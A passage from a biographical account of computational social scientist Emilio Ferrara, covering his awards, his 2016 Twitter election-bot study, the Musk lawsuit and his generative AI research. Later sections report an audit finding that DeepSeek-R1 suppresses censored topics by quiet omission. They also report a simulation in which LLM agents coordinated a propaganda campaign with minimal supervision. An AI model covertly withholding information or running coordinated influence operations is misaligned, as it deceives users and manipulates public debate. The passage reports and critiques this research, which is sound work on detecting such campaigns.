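Luca Luceri works on much the same problems as Ferrara. He earned his doctorate in computer science at Bern after two degrees in telecommunications engineering in Italy. He is a co-principal investigator of INCAS, a DARPA program for detecting and tracking geopolitical influence campaigns, according to *Luca Luceri* (USC Information Sciences Institute).

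Luceri, Ferrara and their co-authors presented a detection model called IOHunter at the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). USC Viterbi's *ISI @ AAAI-25* (2025) describes it as a combination of graph neural networks and language models. In general, a graph neural network represents each account as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list using the lists of linked accounts. Two accounts that write about different things can therefore have similar lists if they are linked to similar accounts. A language model can turn the text of posts into numbers that the network can use. BotOrNot scored one account at a time, whereas IOHunter looks for orchestrated activity, which may include accounts run by real people.

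The conference accepted 23.4 percent of submissions that year. Acceptance means that reviewers thought the paper was sound and interesting, but it does not show that the model would catch a new campaign.

Younger co-authors' relationships to Ferrara are harder to establish, because USC's pages on him do not list his doctoral students. His PeerJ profile includes a 2024 survey article he wrote with Akira Matsui, but does not indicate whether Matsui had been his student.

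### Honors

Ferrara's most selective honor is his 2025 election as a Fellow of AAAI, the main scientific society for AI researchers. AAAI credits him with "pioneering contributions to computational social science", the study of human behavior with large data sets and computer models, and to research on how information spreads and people manipulate it online.

AAAI members nominate candidates for Fellow each February, and a committee of nine Fellows, chaired by the society's most recent past president, selects among them. The committee looks for significant contributions, usually sustained for at least ten years, and gives some weight to leadership in scientific organizations. It elected 16 people in 2025. Lerman became a Fellow in 2022 for network science and for applying AI to computational social science.

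The Complex Systems Society gave Ferrara its Junior Scientific Award, for researchers within ten years of their doctorates, at its 2016 conference in Amsterdam. Some accounts of his career date the award to 2017, but the society's *Junior scientific award* lists Ferrara and Manlio De Domenico for 2016 and two other people for 2017. The society cited his models, algorithms and tools for studying large "techno-social systems", in which people and technology interact. This sentence is identical to one in his nomination, which CNetS quoted at the time, so it is his nominators' description of him and not an independent assessment.

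DARPA gave him its Young Faculty Award in 2016 and a Director's Fellowship in 2018. The Young Faculty Award is for junior faculty, and 36 people received it in 2018, according to *Rising Research Stars* (Fernandez, 2018), a report from another California campus. The fellowship gives selected holders of that award more funding to continue their work. USC's profiles do not explain why DARPA chose him for either. Both are competitive, but they are also research money from an agency that already funded much of his work. They show that DARPA valued his research, but they do not measure his standing among other scientists.

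Ferrara has received two honors from USC's Viterbi School of Engineering. The first, from 2019, is listed as the Viterbi Junior Research Award on his Annenberg profile and as the "Viterbi Scientific Award" on his ISI profile, and neither profile includes the reason for it. He received the second, the Use-Inspired Research Award, on April 28, 2026. USC Viterbi's *The People Behind the Work* (2026) shows the dean, Yannis Yortsos, presenting it. In its notice, ISI praised Ferrara for research that connects theory with practical effects and for advancing the understanding of human behavior and social networks.

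USC Information Sciences Institute's *Honors* is a poor guide to Ferrara's awards and fellowships. It omits the Director's Fellowship, both Viterbi awards and the AAAI fellowship, and it lists his senior membership of the Association for Computing Machinery twice, under 2019 and 2020. It includes a 2015 senior fellowship at UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics and a place among the "Top 100 Big Data Experts", a list by the company Maptive.

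Ferrara's profiles often list commercial recognition alongside scientific awards. In October 2015 IBM named him a "VIP Influencer" for Watson Analytics, one of its data products, and invited him to its Insight conference that month. His ISI profile lists this as "2015 IBM Watson Big Data Influencer", ahead of the DARPA and Complex Systems Society awards in the same sentence. USC's directory of experts for journalists calls it "IBM VIP influence in big data". Inviting an academic to promote interest in a product is a marketing decision, whatever the company thinks of his papers. The "Rising Stars" title he received in 2022 came from Research.com, a website that ranks scientists largely by their publications and citations. The title gives some indication of how often other researchers cite him, but awarding it didn't require a committee to read his work.

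## Research and public statements at USC: from election bots to generative AI

On November 7, 2016, the day before the US presidential election, Ferrara published a study of bots discussing it on Twitter. His co-author was Alessandro Bessi, a doctoral student from Pavia visiting ISI. They estimated that bots made up about 15 percent of the accounts in the discussion and posted about 19 percent of the tweets.

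### The 2016 election study

For *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, Bessi and Ferrara (2016) collected 20.7 million tweets from about 2.8 million accounts in three periods between September 16 and October 21. Their software searched Twitter every ten seconds for 23 hashtags and keywords, such as #trump2016 and #imwithher.

Twitter's limits on data requests made it impossible to test every account. Bessi and Ferrara therefore ran BotOrNot, the Indiana detector, on the 50,000 most active accounts and counted any with a score above 0.5 as a bot. They found 7,183 bots and 40,163 humans, with 2,654 accounts undecided. The bots had posted 2.33 million tweets. From these results, they extrapolated that the whole discussion included 400,000 bots, which had posted 3.8 million tweets.

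The extrapolation assumes that bots are as common among quiet accounts as among the busiest 2 percent. This is unlikely, since heavy posting is one of the signs of a bot, as Bessi and Ferrara noted. The 15 percent estimate is therefore probably too high, even if BotOrNot made no mistakes. The figure for tweets is more reliable because the 50,000 tested accounts posted about 60 percent of them. The accounts BotOrNot flagged posted 11 percent of all the tweets, so bots posted at least that share if the flags were correct.

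No one knows how many of the flagged accounts were actually bots. Bessi and Ferrara checked whether any of the few hundred highest-scoring accounts belonged to organizations such as news agencies, and found none. This check provides little evidence about ordinary people who scored just above 0.5, the group at the center of the later dispute over false positives.

Their most interesting result is that people retweeted bots at about the same rate as they retweeted other people, even though they replied to other people about ten times as often as they replied to bots. A bot that can't hold a conversation can still write or copy a tweet that somebody wants to share.

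Bessi and Ferrara also reported that bots were more common in the densest parts of the retweet network, with their share rising from about 3 percent to more than 12 percent. Some of this rise is probably an artifact, because the densest parts contained fewer accounts that the researchers could not classify, which also raised the share classified as human.

The political results depend on a rough method, in which Bessi and Ferrara assigned accounts to a candidate by their hashtags. By this measure, 11 percent of Trump's supporters and 8 percent of Clinton's were bots. However, they counted #trump and #hillary as signs of support, although a candidate's opponents also use the name. This may explain the odd finding that the negative tweets of "Clinton supporters" were mostly about Clinton.

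Bessi and Ferrara said it was impossible to determine who ran the bots, and listed governments, parties, private organizations and individuals as possible operators. They did not measure opinions or votes, so the study is not evidence that bots changed the election's result. Ferrara sounded more alarmed in public than the data required, though he hedged his comments. UIC Today's *UIC journal shows 'bots' sway political discourse, could impact election* quotes him as warning that bots "could threaten the very integrity" of the election. In USC Today's *Millions of political tweets from fake accounts, USC study finds*, he said of Twitter, "We need to guarantee that this platform is reliable."

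### Russia and the Senate report

The 2016 paper does not attribute the bots to anyone. Some descriptions of Ferrara's career wrongly say that it investigated Russia's Internet Research Agency, the organization behind many fake American accounts.

Ferrara's research on election bots is easy to mistake for research on the Russian agency. One version of his article *How Twitter bots affected the US presidential campaign* opens with the indictment of 13 Russians for using social media to influence the election debate, then turns in the next sentence to his own research, which had found bots created by "unseen groups with unknown agendas". He did study the Russian agency, but in separate papers. *Down the bot hole* (2020) cites one on the agency's 2016 campaign, which he wrote with Adam Badawy, Aseel Addawood and Kristina Lerman.

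According to the same accounts, the Senate Intelligence Committee cited Ferrara's research in the second volume of its report on Russian interference, which covers social media, and the research helped shape the response. The accounts do not explain what the committee took from it. A citation would show that the committee found the research relevant, but not that it regarded the 400,000 bots he reported as Russian or changed any policy because of them.

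### The lawsuit over Musk's purchase of Twitter

In 2022 Ferrara was an expert in the lawsuit between Twitter and Elon Musk. Musk had agreed to buy the company and then tried to withdraw, arguing that Twitter had understated its number of fake and spam accounts. The company sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery to make him complete the purchase.

Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022, before the case reached trial, so Ferrara could not have testified at trial, although he has sometimes been described as a trial witness for the court. In American civil cases, the parties normally hire the experts, not the court. Experts often write reports and answer the other side's questions before a trial, so Ferrara may have done substantial work on the case. Published descriptions of his role do not establish which side hired him or what he concluded about the Twitter accounts.

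### The turn to generative AI

Ferrara started writing about language models soon after ChatGPT's release. In 2023 he published papers on bias in ChatGPT and on detecting bots that use language models, then a broader survey of misuse. *GenAI Against Humanity* (Ferrara, 2023) classifies misuse by three intentions (dishonesty, propaganda and deception) and four kinds of harm (to people, finances, information and society). His main claim was that generative AI had already made possible many abuses that had recently seemed like science fiction.

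Some of his cases were real, such as that of the head of a British energy firm who lost $243,000 in 2019 to a caller using a synthetic copy of his boss's voice. Many others were hypothetical prompts, such as a request for a false financial report from an invented company, so the paper is more useful as a list of possible abuses than as a measure of how common they were. Ferrara recommended labels, watermarks and proof of identity, but acknowledged that most of these would work only on people willing to comply.

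In 2025 he also helped study how a model itself withholds information. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) prompted the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China, then compared its reasoning with its answer on each topic.

Only 12 topics (1.9 percent) got no answer. For another 72 (11.1 percent), the reasoning contained at least one keyword from the topic but the answer contained none. This did not happen with any of 20 comparison topics, such as global warming. Qiu and colleagues concluded that DeepSeek suppressed information mainly by omission, which is harder for a user to notice than a refusal.

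Their evidence about which ideas the model left out is weaker. They gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, treated that model's answer as the one R1 should have given, and looked for words missing from R1's actual answer. Some of the most common missing words were "objective", "dimension" and "comment", which a model might well use while planning an answer and then drop for reasons other than censorship. "Transparency", which was also often missing, is more suggestive. They did not run the same test on a model from outside China, so the audit cannot show how unusual DeepSeek was.

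Ferrara's main argument about generative AI grew out of his research on elections. He and Luca Luceri led a project on the integrity of the 2024 US election. The memo *What Are The Risks of Living in a GenAI Synthetic Reality?* (2024) credits 24 members of the HUMANS Lab for their work on that project. Its subtitle was "The Generative AI Paradox", an idea Ferrara developed at length in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026).

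The paradox is that as fakes become common and convincing, people may have good reason to distrust all digital evidence, including what is real. Ferrara described four layers of the problem. In the first three, software can generate content, identities to post it, and conversations that adapt to the listener. The fourth is institutions, such as courts and banks, whose procedures depend on certain kinds of proof being hard to forge. People who want to escape responsibility benefit whether society believes convincing fakes or believes nothing.

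Ferrara's cases support only part of this claim. In Hong Kong, an employee transferred large sums after a video meeting with fabricated colleagues. In New Hampshire, robocalls imitated a politician's voice to discourage people from voting. Both fakes were meant to be believed, and the Hong Kong employee did believe the first. The paradox is about people rejecting real evidence, which none of his five groups of cases documents directly. Fake receipts come closest, since Ferrara expects them to push companies toward suspecting every receipt. He did turn the claim into testable predictions, such as that more public figures will dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

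### An influence campaign run by LLM agents

The bots Ferrara studied in 2016 followed scripts, but LLM agents, programs in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions, can write their own posts and react to what others do. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando et al., 2025), which Ferrara wrote with six others, tested whether a group of such agents would coordinate like a real influence operation. The Web Conference accepted the paper for 2026.

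The researchers built a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators told to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag that only they were given at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from a 2020 election dataset that Ferrara had helped to create. Half of the 40 sympathized with the campaign's politics and half opposed them. Each simulation lasted 50 rounds. In every round, an agent received up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from random other accounts, and could post, comment, repost or follow someone.

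The team compared three conditions and ran each three times. In the goal-only condition, the operators had their task but no information about who else was working on it. In the teammate condition, they also had one another's names. In the strategy condition, they had the names and held a private discussion every five rounds, in which they reviewed their results and each made three recommendations. A separate agent counted the recurring ideas and returned the top five as the group's plan.

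| Measure | Goal only | Teammates | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reposts that went to other operators | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Share of operators' comments that went to other operators | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Density of links among operators | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Similarity of operators' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what operators reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
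| Reposts by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Density is the fraction of possible links that exist. Ten operators can have 90 one-way links, so the rise from 0.74 to 0.89 is from about 67 links to about 80. To measure similarity, the researchers converted each post to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists, with 1 meaning identical. Ordinary users' posts scored only about 0.62.

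Orlando and colleagues emphasized that giving the operators their teammates' names worked almost as well as letting them plan together. Operators who had the names copied successful messages and reposted one another, and some gave their teammates' support as the reason. If this is right, a campaign would need very little organization, and investigators could not count on finding a command structure.

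However, the operators may have cooperated more because the prompt told them to, and not simply because they knew who their teammates were. According to the main text, no operators received explicit guidelines on coordination, but the appendix describes the teammate prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination".

Most of the coordination also appeared before any operator had a list of names. An operator choosing accounts to repost at random would pick another operator about 18 percent of the time, since 9 of the other 49 agents are operators. In the goal-only condition, operators already did so 82 percent of the time. Ten copies of one model with the same task and hashtag will naturally write similar posts and like what the others write. Real operators, or agents running on different models, might have less in common.

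The campaign had a moderate effect on ordinary users. They reposted operators more as coordination increased, but they did not comment more, and the operators' audience did not become more diverse. More than 80 percent of sympathetic users adopted the hashtag after seeing about ten of the operators' posts, while opponents took longer. The share of original posts with the hashtag was 0.42 in the goal-only condition and 0.54 in the strategy condition. That difference could be due to chance, since there were only three runs of each condition and the goal-only runs had a standard deviation of 0.19.

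The larger limitation is that the ordinary users were language models too. Their reposts show how Llama behaves when it plays a voter, which may not be how voters behave. Orlando and colleagues acknowledged that the study was small and used only one model and one hashtag. Ballon (2026) reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that the team later ran 500 agents with consistent results, which helps with the small scale but not with the reliance on one model and one hashtag. Luceri told Ballon that the paper showed "this is not a future threat". The paper does show that agents can coordinate with little supervision, but not whether they could persuade anyone.

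In *Five Myths About Influence Operations*, Ferrara (2026) analyzed 25 million tweets from seven real state campaigns. Reposts within a campaign supplied between 0.1 and 5.3 percent of the reach of its most successful posts, and the rest came from an audience the campaign did not control. The mutual reposting that was so strong in the simulation may therefore do little to spread a message. He also found that the campaigns followed scripts and rarely seemed to adapt to feedback, unlike the simulated operators.

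The same study supports detecting such campaigns by looking for coordination. The accounts' language had become less like that of the 2016 Russian trolls, but the accounts still coordinated 7 to 70 times more tightly than comparable real users.

Gian Marco Orlando of Naples and Jinyi Ye of USC contributed equally to the agent study as lead authors. Ferrara and Luceri jointly advise Ye, and Luceri advises another co-author, Mahdi Saeedi. Orlando, Vincenzo Moscato and Valerio La Gatta had helped develop the simulation software in an earlier project. The paper does not specify who did the remaining work, so Ferrara's share beyond supervising Ye is unclear. Luceri and Ye, not Ferrara, spoke about the study in USC's announcement.

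### Views on policy

Ferrara's proposals have become more specific since 2016, when he mostly called for reliable platforms. In *GenAI Against Humanity*, he called the problem "not just a technological endeavor but a global responsibility", a general statement that is hard to act on. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, he gave governments, companies, institutions and researchers separate tasks and argued that none of these tasks could replace the others.

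He wants governments to require disclosure of synthetic political advertising and automated outreach to voters. He also wants them to require rapid responses to impersonation and to intimate images made without consent, and to set minimum standards of authentication for election announcements and large payments. "The objective is not censorship but accountability," he wrote. He thinks platforms should slow the spread of unverified media during elections and crises, even when they cannot tell whether an item is fake. He also thinks banks and other institutions should stop treating a familiar face or voice as proof of identity, and should confirm large transfers through a separate channel.

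He is also less confident in technical fixes than he was in 2023. He still sees a use for watermarks, but warns that people can remove them or use a generator that never adds them. He prefers records of where media came from and who has handled it, which can make genuine material more credible without identifying every fake. He does not want to leave verification to the public, because "individuals cannot be expected to personally authenticate everything they see".

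The proposals for platforms may be the hardest to put into practice. Luceri pointed out to Ballon that aggressive bot detection could shrink a company's count of active users, and slowing down popular posts could also reduce the attention it gets. This strengthens Ferrara's case for legal obligations, though he has not estimated what they would cost or how many real users they would inconvenience. He recognizes that stricter verification can hurt people who lack lawyers, specialized tools or verified identities, and wants researchers to measure who bears that burden.
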